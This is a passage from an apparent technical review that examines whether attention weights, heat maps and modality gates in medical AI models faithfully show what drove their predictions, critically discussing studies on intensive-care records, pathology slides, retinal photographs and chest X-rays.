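This advice is sound for anyone who wants a list of risk factors, but the study doesn't show that the weights were unfaithful. An effect size describes the data, and a network may base its predictions on other variables that carry the same information. Removing glucose from the input and measuring the change in the predictions would have shown whether the models relied on it. The effect sizes were also an imperfect standard of comparison, since two of the six largest belonged to survey weights, which are numbers that correct for how the survey sampled households.

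Missing data are another concern. Kim and colleagues rescaled real values to lie between 0 and 1 but entered each missing value as 99,999. A single missing answer could dominate a weighted sum of the inputs, so training may have reduced the weight on variables with many missing values, whatever their medical importance. Kim and colleagues concede that this coding is not robust.

### Agreement with a logistic regression

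Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models* (2021). They selected 10,616 patients with cardiovascular disease from MIMIC-III and used 48 variables from the first ten hours in intensive care to predict death within the next seven days. About 6.6% of the patients died.

They adapted their attention layer from *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, a 2019 paper by Kaji and colleagues that applied attention directly to the input variables instead of to embeddings. In each hour, a softmax gives the 48 variables weights that sum to 1, and the network multiplies each value by its weight before passing all 48 to an LSTM. These weights are gates because the network does not sum the scaled values at this point, and the LSTM can offset a small gate with a larger parameter of its own.

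Gandin and colleagues got one figure per variable by averaging each patient's weights over the ten hours and taking the median over all patients. They then fitted a penalised logistic regression to the same data and compared the figures with the absolute values of its coefficients. For variables that changed over time, the regression used the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and the comparison used whichever of these had the largest coefficient. The correlation was 0.611 (95% confidence interval 0.395 to 0.763).

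The highest-ranked variables, on average across ten models, were norepinephrine and phenylephrine (two drugs that raise blood pressure), followed by creatinine, male sex, blood urea nitrogen and age. All are plausible predictors of death in intensive care. Gandin and colleagues see the results as support for using attention to make such models more interpretable.

A correlation of 0.611 means that the regression coefficients account for about 37% of the variation in the weights. It comes from the first of the ten models, so it doesn't show how much the agreement depends on the training run. It also compares two different models, but the LSTM was only slightly more accurate than the regression (area under the ROC curve of 0.790 against 0.779), so both may have learned much the same relationships. If they did, the correlation is some evidence that the weights reflect which variables the LSTM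 used across the whole group. The evidence is indirect because Gandin and colleagues didn't test how changing a weight or input affected the predictions.

Their results don't necessarily conflict with the Korean ones. Kim and colleagues compared weights with the effect of each variable alone, whereas a regression coefficient accounts for the other variables in the model, as a network can.

Agreement over a group is also weak evidence about one patient. Gandin and colleagues show heat maps for two patients with similar heart conditions, one of whom survived. Oxygen saturation had the largest weight for both. It was very low only in the first hour in the survivor, and it did not improve in the patient who died. They say the survivor had a respiratory failure that quickly resolved, but that account comes from the saturation readings rather than the weights. The weights look similar for both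 patients because, as Gandin and colleagues note, they don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the risk.

### Masking the most attended variables

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested faithfulness by changing the weights of a trained model. CVTA (Cross-Variable Temporal Attention) forecasts the next value of each variable. It keeps only the latest value of each variable, the time since that measurement and the slope between the last two readings. One attention layer combines the latest values of all the variables and another combines the slopes. Each produces a correction, and the forecast is

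last observed value + correction from values + correction from slopes

The test data come from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge and contain 37 variables measured in intensive-care patients. The target is the next reading, on average just over an hour ahead, not a diagnosis or death.

Joshi and Hauskrecht followed the erasure test that Serrano and Smith had used on text. For each forecast, they set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the change in the mean squared error. They then did the same with the three smallest weights. Masking the top three raised the error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), to nearly 20 times its normal value of about 0.0023 on these data. Masking the bottom three changed the error by −0.00001, about half a percent of its normal value. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

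The effect differed greatly between the variables the model was forecasting. The table gives the squared errors for five of them, multiplied by 1,000.

| Variable forecast | Normal error | Top three masked | Bottom three masked | Increase with top three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 | 131 times |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 1.02 | 47 times |
| Creatinine | 2.02 | 9.06 | 2.02 | 4.5 times |
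| Lactate | 4.66 | 8.58 | 4.68 | 1.8 times |
| Troponin I | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 | 1.2 times |

The results for the top three show that the model depends on those weights, strongly for oxygen saturation and only a little for troponin. The results for the bottom three add less evidence than they seem to, because changing a weight from nearly zero to exactly zero can hardly change a weighted sum, whatever the item contains. The top three can hold a large share of the total weight, as much as half in one of Joshi and Hauskrecht's examples, so some difference between the two tests is expected from the sizes of the weights alone. A comparison with three variables chosen by gradients would have been a stricter test, since gradients often did better than weights in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

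The test also removes weights rather than inputs. The last observed value enters the forecast directly, without passing through the attention layers. In the same example, a patient's lactate was 16.96 mmol/L and the model forecast 21.33. The corrections added 4.13 and 0.24, so about 80% of the forecast was the previous reading. Bicarbonate had the largest attention weight, at 0.22, followed by lactate at 0.17. A clinician who took these weights as an explanation of the whole forecast would conclude that bicarbonate mattered most, but the weights describe only how the model arrived at the rise of 4.37.

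### Why both results can be true

Joshi and Hauskrecht's result is compatible with the instability that Yadav and Subbian found, because Joshi and Hauskrecht used masking to test the weights within a trained model, while Yadav and Subbian compared weights across 1,000 LSTMs. The narrow confidence interval for CVTA comes from resampling the forecasts, so it doesn't cover variation between training runs. CVTA might pass the masking test after every run and still give the largest weights to different variables each time.

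The designs also differ. CVTA computes the vector for each variable from that variable's own data and then applies a single round of attention, so a weight on creatinine applies to creatinine, as in RETAIN, and not to a mixture of everything the network has processed so far. CVTA also uses only the latest value of each variable instead of a long series of similar readings, so the weights have fewer duplicates to shift between. Both features probably make its weights more faithful than those of a typical LSTM, and the second may make them more stable.

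How well attention weights explain a prediction may also depend on the task. A forecast of the next sodium reading has a few obvious inputs to rely on, while a prediction of death can draw on many partly interchangeable signs of severe illness. Running the masking test on each of the 1,000 LSTMs would show whether their conflicting maps faithfully describe different models or whether the weights had little to do with the predictions.

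## Do attention maps show what decided a prediction from a medical image?

Attention maps of medical images can find a tumour when the task is to detect one, but they do much worse when the model has to weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis. The weights are usually assigned to patches of the image, and papers draw them as a coloured map over the picture. A reader who sees red over a tumour will naturally conclude that it led to the diagnosis, and papers often encourage this. For instance, *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) places a heat map of a lung cancer slide beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour and says that attention scores help identify the patches "most relevant to the diagnosis".

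### From a tissue slide to a heat map

Many slide models still use the design of Ilse and colleagues. A program cuts the slide into patches and discards the nearly empty ones. An encoder turns each remaining patch k into a vector hₖ, called an embedding, from that patch alone. The gated version of the scoring network then computes

eₖ = wᵀ[tanh(Vhₖ) ⊙ σ(Uhₖ)]

where w, V and U are learned. Ilse and colleagues added the sigmoid factor because tanh is nearly a straight line between −1 and 1, which could limit the patterns that the scores capture. The rest is ordinary attention pooling: a softmax converts the scores into weights aₖ, and a classifier turns the weighted sum of the embeddings into the slide score, for example a probability of cancer.

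To draw the heat map, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights of each image to run from 0 to 1:

aₖ′ = (aₖ − min a) / (max a − min a)

Some rescaling is necessary, because the average weight on a slide with 10,000 patches is only 0.0001. But this formula gives every slide at least one patch in the strongest colour, even a slide with no tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022), which used the same rescaling on lymph node slides, reports that the attention maps of tumour-free slides always contained strong false-positive regions. The formula probably explains part of this result.

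Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences, as it would with the nearly uniform weights of the EEG networks. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of attention that passes each score through a sigmoid before the softmax. All the scores then lie between 0 and 1, so no patch can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of any other, however different their colours on the map.

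The original experiments included a version of the uniform-weights test. On 58 breast images, a network that averaged the embeddings had an area under the ROC curve of 0.796, compared with 0.775 for plain attention and 0.799 for gated attention, so learned weights were hardly necessary for that task. They helped somewhat on 100 colon images, where averaging scored 0.940 and both kinds of attention scored 0.968.

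### Evidence for, evidence against and context

An image patch, like an entry in a patient's record, contributes its weight times its output score, aₖsₖ, to the prediction. A patch with a large weight may therefore support the diagnosis, oppose it, or have little effect beyond reducing the weight of other patches. A heat map of the weights would show all three in the same red.

This matters less under the classic assumption of multiple-instance learning, that a slide is positive if at least one of its patches is. Tumour is then the only kind of evidence, and normal patches lack it. But *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) points out that many tasks don't fit this assumption. When a model predicts survival, a strong immune response may point to a longer life and an aggressive tumour pattern to a shorter one. A gene mutation may alter the tumour, the surrounding tissue and the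 healthy tissue, so that no single patch is informative without the others. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) adds that heat maps highlight influential regions without explaining how the model combines the evidence from them.

A large weight may also have nothing to do with disease. Hashimoto and colleagues mention staining artefacts and biases in the dataset as possible causes. They propose testing whether a patch with a high attention score differs significantly from normal tissue. The test finds the most similar patches in a collection of normal tissue and compares the highlighted patch with the most central of these. The p-value is adjusted because the data determined which patches to compare. A significant result would show that the patch is unusual, but not that it decided the prediction.

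Redundancy is another problem, because a large tumour can fill thousands of similar patches. *ReaMIL* (2026) notes that patches with high attention may be redundant or partly spurious, and may not be enough to reproduce the prediction by themselves.

The map can also mislead about shape. When the red patches trace a gland or the edge of a tumour, a pathologist may assume that the model recognised that structure. Plain attention pooling can't recognise a structure larger than a patch, because it sums over the patches and the sum is the same whatever their order. Li and Su demonstrated this in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), using sets of digit images in which only the layout determined the label. Attention pooling had an area under the ROC curve of 0.505, about chance level. TransMIL, a transformer designed to relate patches to one another, reached only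 0.532. Li and Su also shuffled the positions of patches on breast cancer slides and found that the accuracy of several such models hardly changed.

### Removing patches from slides

Hense and colleagues compared attention maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method. LRP passes the score of the chosen class back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer. The shares of all the patches therefore add up to the output. Their version, xMIL-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. For attention pooling followed by a linear output layer without a constant term, the share of patch k is exactly aₖsₖ, its attention weight multiplied by the output score that the attention map leaves out.

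Researchers compared attention with xMIL-LRP, first on sets of handwritten digits where they knew which images were evidence for or against each label. In one task, 4, 6 and 8 counted as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative, and the label depended on whether a set contained more kinds of positive digit than negative. They measured how well each method ranked supporting images highest and opposing images lowest. Attention scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for random scores, while xMIL-LRP scored 0.91. The attention map failed even though the model had learned the task, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97.

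The tests on real tissue covered four tasks: finding metastases in lymph nodes (the CAMELYON16 dataset), telling two types of lung cancer apart, detecting human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours, and predicting a mutation of the TP53 gene in lung cancer. Slides averaged about 10,000 patches. For each correctly classified slide, Hense and colleagues removed whole patches and measured the area under the deletion curve (lower is better). "One patch alone" ranks each patch by the model's output when given only that patch.

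| Task | Model | Random order | Attention | One patch alone | xMIL-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases | Attention pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Metastases | TransMIL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Lung cancer type | Attention pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Lung cancer type | TransMIL | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV | Attention pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
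| HPV | TransMIL | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation | Attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TP53 mutation | TransMIL | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

For TransMIL, "attention" means attention rollout. xMIL-LRP had the lowest score in every row. Attention came closest to xMIL-LRP on metastases with attention pooling, where the evidence points mostly in one direction. On HPV, attention's advantage over a random order was not significant.

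Attention clearly beat a random order on TP53 and, for TransMIL, also beat the ranking by single patches, so Hense and colleagues' conclusion that attention was not faithful outside tumour detection is a little too strong. Post-hoc methods aren't necessarily better than attention, since integrated gradients did no better than a random order for TransMIL on three of the four tasks.

Removing patches is probably a fairer test than blackening pixels, because slides vary in size and these models already handle different numbers of patches. But the test tracks the probability of one class, which favours class-specific maps, as it did in the breast MRI study. So attention's poor results are partly due to its weights having no sign, which is still a defect if a pathologist wants to know why the model chose a particular diagnosis.

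In one case, the model wrongly classified a tumour as HPV-negative, with a score close to 0. The LRP map showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist who examined the border found more lymphocytes there, a known though not universal sign of HPV. The attention map neither separated the two regions nor explained the negative result. Testing one patch at a time didn't explain it either, because every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own, even though the whole slide scored near 0. On another slide with a simpler pattern, the attention map was also reasonable.

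LRP holds the attention weights constant, so, like RETAIN's contribution formula, it leaves out a patch's effect on the weights of other patches. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds that LRP's results depend on the choice of propagation rule, that it must be adapted to each type of network, and that it is still used only in research.

### Attention trained with a counterfactual

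Another approach changes the training to make the attention weights more informative. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) adds a second attention network to the ordinary design. Both networks receive the same embeddings and feed the same classifier, so their predictions can differ only because of their attention weights. The original "factual" network makes the model's prediction, while the added "counterfactual" network learns weights that undermine it.

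Let u and u′ be the scores of the two networks before the softmax, and F and F′ the class logits that result from them. Training minimises

L = (error of the factual prediction) + α · CE(softmax(F − F′), y) + λ · D(u, u′)

where y is the true class, CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong classification, and α and λ set the strength of the two added terms. The middle term is small when the factual weights support the true class much more than the counterfactual weights do. The last term keeps the two sets of scores close together. For D, Chraki and colleagues tried both the average absolute difference (L1) and a measure based on the cosine.

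Suppose a malignant slide has factual logits of 2.0 for malignant and 0 for benign, and counterfactual logits of 0.5 and 1.0. The differences are 1.5 and −1.0, so the middle term is log(1 + e⁻²·⁵) ≈ 0.08. If both networks gave the same weights, the differences would be 0 and the term would be log 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore rewards moving weight between patches in ways that change the prediction.

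Which patches are these? For a linear classifier, Chraki and colleagues show that raising a patch's attention score changes the logit of a class at the rate

∂F/∂uⱼ = aⱼ(sⱼ − μ)

where μ is the average output score over the slide, weighted by attention. This is the same comparison with the average that determines the effect of deleting an entry from a record. The added term pushes factual weight towards patches that support the true class more than average, and counterfactual weight away from them.

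Chraki and colleagues tested the maps on two of the digit tasks from *xMIL*. In Four Bags, the class depends on whether a set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, so an 8 is evidence for two of the classes and against the other two. In Adjacent Pairs, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 counts as evidence only if the set also contains a 3. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for finding the supporting images and for finding both supporting and opposing images.

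| Task | Source of the scores | Supporting | Supporting and opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent Pairs | Random | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Adjacent Pairs | Ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Adjacent Pairs | Ordinary model, one image alone | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Adjacent Pairs | CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Four Bags | Random | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Four Bags | Ordinary attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Four Bags | Ordinary model, one image alone | 87.9 | 87.7 |
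| Four Bags | CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 |

Ordinary attention was good at finding supporting images in Four Bags, and CAR-MIL did no better. The large gain is in the last column, and most of it probably comes from having a second map. Chraki and colleagues had to treat the smallest ordinary attention weights as the strongest opposing evidence, although a small weight usually means that an image is irrelevant. The factual map did improve in Adjacent Pairs, but so did the model, whose area under the ROC curve rose from 85.7% to 94.1%. The better evidence maps may therefore partly reflect that the model learned the task better.

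Chraki and colleagues also removed patches from breast cancer slides, 1% at a time. CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, while the ordinary attention model's confidence sometimes rose as highly weighted patches were removed. Removing a patch with a large weight and a below-average output score should raise confidence. But the ordinary model's patches were ranked by attention weight, and CAR-MIL's by the gap between its factual and counterfactual scores. The result therefore supports the gap as an explanation, not the factual map that a pathologist would most likely see. They don't report a summary figure for the curves, such as the area under them, and they didn't compare the gap with relevance propagation on the same slides.

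The meaning of the counterfactual map also depends on the measure chosen for D. With L1, the factual and counterfactual maps of slides from BRACS, a collection of breast biopsies, had an average correlation of −0.67, so they highlighted largely opposite regions. With the cosine measure, the correlation averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so some pairs of maps were similar and others opposed. This variation makes it hard to interpret the counterfactual map as evidence against the diagnosis.

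Across five pathology datasets, the method performed about as well as ordinary attention or somewhat better. The largest gain in the area under the ROC curve was for TP53 mutations, from 74.0% to 78.1%, though both figures varied by about four points between folds. Additive patch models score every patch and then add up the scores, so they show whether each patch counted for or against a prediction without a second map.

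### Agreement with marked lesions

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and leaves small lesions such as haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (Papadopoulos, Topouzis and Delopoulos, 2021) presents a network that predicts from a photograph of the retina whether the patient needs a referral. The network cuts the photograph into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and pools them with attention. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained it on about 28,000 photographs, each with a single grade for the whole eye. An average of five such models had an area under the ROC curve of 0.976 on a separate dataset.

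The test of the attention weights used about 80 photographs on which experts had marked every lesion. It measured, across 259,920 overlapping patches, how well a patch's weight predicted whether the patch contained even a single pixel of a lesion.

| Lesion | Share of patches with the lesion | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 37% | 0.760 | 0.611 |
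| Haemorrhages | 30% | 0.745 | 0.528 |
| Exudates | 37% | 0.749 | 0.591 |
| Any lesion | 60% | 0.800 | 0.869 |

An area of 0.800 means that a patch with a lesion had a larger weight than a patch without one in 80% of pairs. The 0.869 is less impressive than it looks, because random weights would score about 0.60 when 60% of the patches contain a lesion. Still, the network learned to give larger weights to patches with lesions without being shown where the lesions were. In nine photographs that Papadopoulos and colleagues plotted, patches with more lesion area also tended to get larger weights.

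The study describes the maps as highlighting regions that "directly contributed" to a prediction, but their overlap with lesions doesn't test this. Nobody covered the lesions and reran the network, so the study doesn't show how much the predicted probability depends on them. The network could be using blood vessels or image quality in the same patches, since a patch with one lesion pixel contains 4,095 other pixels.

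The explanation of the network's mistakes has the same gap. When the network classified a healthy eye as diseased, the map often highlighted tiny spots or bright marks resembling lesions. The map is useful for identifying these marks as plausible causes of the errors. Editing a mark out of the photograph and measuring the change in the prediction would test whether it contributed.

Overlap can also be low in a very accurate model. In Chraki and colleagues' experiments on CAMELYON16, TransMIL detected metastases with an area under the ROC curve of 99.9%, but its attention map scored 28.2% for finding the tumour patches, compared with 93.2% for ordinary attention pooling. TransMIL mixes information between patches, which may explain the difference.

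### Vision-language models for chest X-rays

A medical vision-language model takes an image and a written question and generates a written answer. It turns the image into a grid of tokens, which a large transformer processes together with the words of the question. The model has no single weighted sum over patches, so researchers usually build the heat map by averaging the attention from the last word to the image tokens over several heads and layers.

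In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan audited attention maps on chest X-rays in *Attention Without Grounding*. They tested the vision-language model MedGemma-4B in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions, one with changes to five of its 34 layers and one with changes to all of them. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, two vision-language models built for chest X-rays, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared these with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet.

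Two of the maps, raw attention and rollout, use only attention weights, and a third multiplies attention by gradients. Winsor-CAM and integrated gradients are gradient methods, while RISE hides random parts of the image. The maps for the two classifiers all came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, so the groups differ in both the model and the explanation method.

The first test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. For the original MedGemma, the attention score for the radiologists' box was 0.037. Boxes in the wrong place scored higher, at 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.052 for a distant one and 0.048 for one of random size. The attention map therefore didn't favour the finding. The two fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

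In the second test, on 643 cases with precise outlines, the results were less clear. The best attention map, from the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, had its brightest point inside the outline in 42.9% of cases and 21.4% of its total attention inside. A shuffled map put about 15% inside, so the attention did favour the right region, although Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the 21.4% as a failure. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM map scored 37.5% and 20.9% on the same two measures, no better than MedGemma's attention. Rollout and Winsor-CAM were close to chance, and Qwen3-VL's brightest point never fell inside the outline.

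The third test came closest to measuring what decided the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each image into a grid of 256 squares for most models and 64 for Qwen3-VL. They covered one square at a time with grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell, then correlated these effects with raw attention. The table also shows how much of each map lay inside the radiologist's box, and covers 474 X-rays for MedGemma and 637 for the others.

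| Model | Correlation of attention with the effect of covering | Share of the effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

All the confidence intervals exclude zero. For MedGemma, the squares with more attention tended to matter slightly less, and the model depended on the radiologist's box more than its attention map suggested. A fifth of Qwen3-VL's attention lay inside the box, but covering that region had little effect. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation between attention and importance, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its answers came almost entirely from the question, so its attention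 map can't explain much about them.

Integrated gradients did no better than raw attention at predicting the effect of covering parts of the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the direction of each effect, the correlations for MedGemma ranged from −0.20 to −0.26 for raw attention and from −0.21 to −0.28 for integrated gradients, and were close to 0 for RISE. On a second dataset of 300 questions, the correlation for raw attention was slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The safer conclusion is that attention was nearly unrelated to the effect of covering, rather than reliably opposed to it.

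However, covering one small square at a time may leave the prediction unchanged even if the model relies on an enlarged heart, because the heart spans many squares. The image encoder may also store information about the whole X-ray in tokens from unimportant areas, as text models seem to do with punctuation.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests and that the classifiers passed all three. Their evidence for the first claim is good, but the second goes further than their figures, because they give no correlation between Grad-CAM and the effect of covering parts of the image for either classifier. When they restored pixels in order of importance, the DenseNet scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 was statistically significant, but the largest effect among the vision-language models was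 the same size. Earlier benchmarks had already found limits in saliency maps for chest X-ray classifiers.

CheXagent doesn't make its attention to the image available, so it was tested without a heat map. The test compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box around the finding with that of covering a random region of the same size. On the first dataset the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On the second it was 0.568, or 0.692 when the region was blurred instead of greyed out. The model thus relied on the marked finding in the second set of X-rays, but no such reliance was detected in the first.

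## Do gates show which data source decided a prediction?

A gate can multiply the vector for each modality, such as notes, laboratory values or images, by a number. In simple experiments where only one modality carries any information, this number can show very well which modality a prediction came from. It is much less reliable in clinical models, because the vectors can differ in size, can already contain information from other modalities, and may hardly affect the output.

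### Gated units and mixtures of experts

The gated multimodal unit that Arevalo and colleagues tested on films has a separate gate for each coordinate of the combined vector, and their models had between 64 and 512 coordinates. The figure in a statement such as "the model relied 70% on the poster" is therefore an average over many gates, whose values may differ.

The best evidence that such gates show an input's importance comes from artificial data. In each example, a hidden variable determined which of two inputs carried information about the class, and the other input was noise. Arevalo and colleagues trained a single unit on these examples 1,000 times without giving it the hidden variable. It beat a logistic regression in 370 runs and tied in the rest. The correlation between its gate and the hidden variable was 1, which means the unit had learned which input was informative.

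On real films, the gates mostly gave more weight to the plot, but gave more to the poster for animation and family films. This partly matches the performance of models that used only one modality. For animation, the poster-only model had a higher F1 score than the plot-only model (0.61 against 0.43), but for family films its score was slightly lower (0.46 against 0.50). The analysis covered only the gates most closely related to the predictions.

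*A Multimodal Framework for the Assessment of the Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2024) applies the design in psychiatry, using a simplified unit with one gate to combine its modalities. The printed equation, h = z·h₁ + z·h₂, multiplies both modalities by the same gate. The second z is probably a misprint for 1 − z, because a gate that scales both modalities equally can't favour either.

A mixture of experts applies the same idea to predictions instead of hidden vectors. Each expert k is a model that makes its own prediction fₖ, and a gating network computes weights gₖ that sum to 1:

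ŷ = Σ gₖfₖ

Suppose an expert for laboratory values predicts a 5% risk of death and has a weight of 0.8, while an expert for notes predicts 90% and has a weight of 0.2. The combined risk is 22%, and 18 of the 22 points come from the notes, even though their weight is only a quarter of the laboratory weight. The weights alone would again mislead, but a reader can multiply each weight by its expert's output to get that source's contribution, because the output is already a risk. Many newer systems lose this advantage because their experts pass on hidden vectors instead of risks.

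### Gates when an input fails

Engineers noticed problems with gates around the time of the dispute over attention in text. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (Shim, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reported that the fusion weights of an existing gated network were unstable and did not consistently reflect how important each input was. The data came from phone sensors and cars, not patients.

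Shim and colleagues tested gates in a network that had to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from nine sensor signals, eight of which were replaced with random noise. A good gate should give a noisy signal a weight near zero. But the weights for one accelerometer signal were often around 0.4 when the signal was pure noise, and many were low when it was the only clean signal. The gates also barely improved accuracy, which was 62.9% with them and 62.1% without.

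Shim and colleagues then trained a small separate model on each signal and used its errors to set a target for that signal's weight. With these targets, a signal's weight was mostly between 0.33 and 0.45 when the signal was clean and between 0.06 and 0.10 when it was noise. Accuracy rose to 67.1%. Gates can thus reflect the quality of an input if they are trained to, though the eight noisy signals together still received more than half of the total weight.

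Some gates do respond to a missing input without such guidance. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026), a study of sentiment recognition in video, removed the images from a trained model's input, and the image gates closed while the sound gates opened. This shows that the gates can detect an empty input, which is much easier than ranking several intact ones, though the paper takes it as evidence of genuine control over each modality.

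### Replacing each patient's gates with the average

If a gate explains why one patient's prediction differs from another's, replacing it with its average over all patients should change the predictions. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks that outline prostate cancer. The networks used a softmax gate to weight three MRI images: a T2-weighted image, which shows anatomy, and two diffusion images, which reflect how freely water moves in the tissue.

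Shu and colleagues trained the same gates on 1,500 examinations inside two kinds of network: nnU-Net, which is convolutional, and Mamba, which processes the image as a sequence. The T2-weighted image received a similar average weight in both, 0.52 in nnU-Net and 0.47 in Mamba, and the diffusion images shared the rest. But the weights varied much less across patients in nnU-Net, with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.037 in Mamba.

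Replacing each patient's gate weights with the average weights left nnU-Net's performance practically unchanged in all 15 trained models. In Mamba, it lowered the overlap between the predicted and true outlines in all 15, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nnU-Net gates therefore acted as constants, and displaying them beside a patient's scan would give no information about that patient. The Mamba gates did carry useful information about individual cases. Shu and colleagues describe this as routing by image quality, but the replacement test shows only that the variation helps, and the weights could depend on some other property of the scans.

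It is also surprising that the T2-weighted image received the largest weight, because the diffusion images carry most of the signal for significant cancer according to the standard radiology guidelines. The network may have needed to weight the T2-weighted image heavily to locate the tumour's boundary, or the large weight may only have compensated for smaller vectors.

*Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) reports a similar test on recordings of humour and sarcasm. It combined separate predictions from text, sound and video, using either learned gates or equal weights of one third. Across five set-ups, accuracy with equal weights ranged from 0.12 points higher to 1.45 points lower than with learned gates. The gates put 97% of the weight on text for one headline and 90% on sound for one joke. A user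 would see two very different explanations, even though replacing the gates with equal weights changed accuracy little.

Learned gates improve predictions in some clinical models. On UK Biobank, a large British health study, *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) reports an accuracy of 68.2% with a learned gate and 65.7% without one. *GAUGE* (2026), a system for patients with missing modalities, did better with a separate gate for each piece of evidence than with one gate per modality, by as much as 3.34 points in the area under the ROC curve on a heart attack dataset. One gate for a whole table of values can't suppress the uninformative ones without also suppressing the useful ones, and in some cases it did worse than no gating. This also limits interpretation, because a single number for "laboratory values" can't show that creatinine mattered and sodium did not.

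### Ten routes through an intensive-care record

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed to show how modalities work together. It uses stays from MIMIC-IV that include structured data (vital signs and other regular measurements), clinical notes and chest X-rays. One version predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of each stay, using 6,677 stays. Another recognises 25 conditions from 11,230 complete stays, excluding discharge summaries because they would reveal the answers.

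The model turns each stay into ten vectors, called routes. Three routes contain one modality each. Six contain an ordered pair. For instance, one route starts with the X-ray and uses attention to add information from the notes, while another starts with the notes and adds information from the X-ray. The tenth route merges all the pairs. For each condition, the model then computes

d = Σ Rᵣαᵣeᵣ

where eᵣ is the vector of route r. The activation αᵣ is a sigmoid gate that depends on the patient. The routing coefficient Rᵣ depends on both the patient and the condition, and the ten coefficients sum to 1. An output layer converts d into a prediction. Hooman and colleagues multiply the activation by the coefficient and call the product αᵣRᵣ the route's effective contribution. A route with an activation of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.2 would thus have a contribution of 0.18.

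The model predicted death with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative, a mixture of experts called MoE-Health. For the 25 conditions, the averages were 0.78 and 0.75. Removing the activations lowered the area for death to 0.71, and removing the coefficients lowered it to 0.72, so the weights as a set contribute to the model's performance.

To check what the model relies on, Hooman and colleagues removed a modality from the trained model, along with every route that used it. The most striking result was for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes. The F1 score was 0.61 with all the data, 0.60 without X-rays and 0.12 without notes, so the model evidently identified these cases from the notes. Without this test, a hospital would not know that the model fails almost completely on these cases when the notes are late.

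### Do the routing weights match what the model relies on?

Hooman and colleagues conclude that these experiments validate the routing weights as a measure of what the model relies on, but the stroke result suggests otherwise. The route with the largest weight, 40%, started with the X-ray and added the notes, yet removing the X-ray lowered performance by only 0.01. A clinician who saw that weight could easily conclude that the chest X-ray had helped to identify the stroke.

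Hooman and colleagues suggest that the model had found a shortcut based on spurious correlations between keywords in the notes and signals in the images. A simpler possible explanation is that all the useful information in the route's vector came from the notes, since the vector includes whatever the attention step took from them. Relying on the notes is also not necessarily spurious, because a note may mention the stroke.

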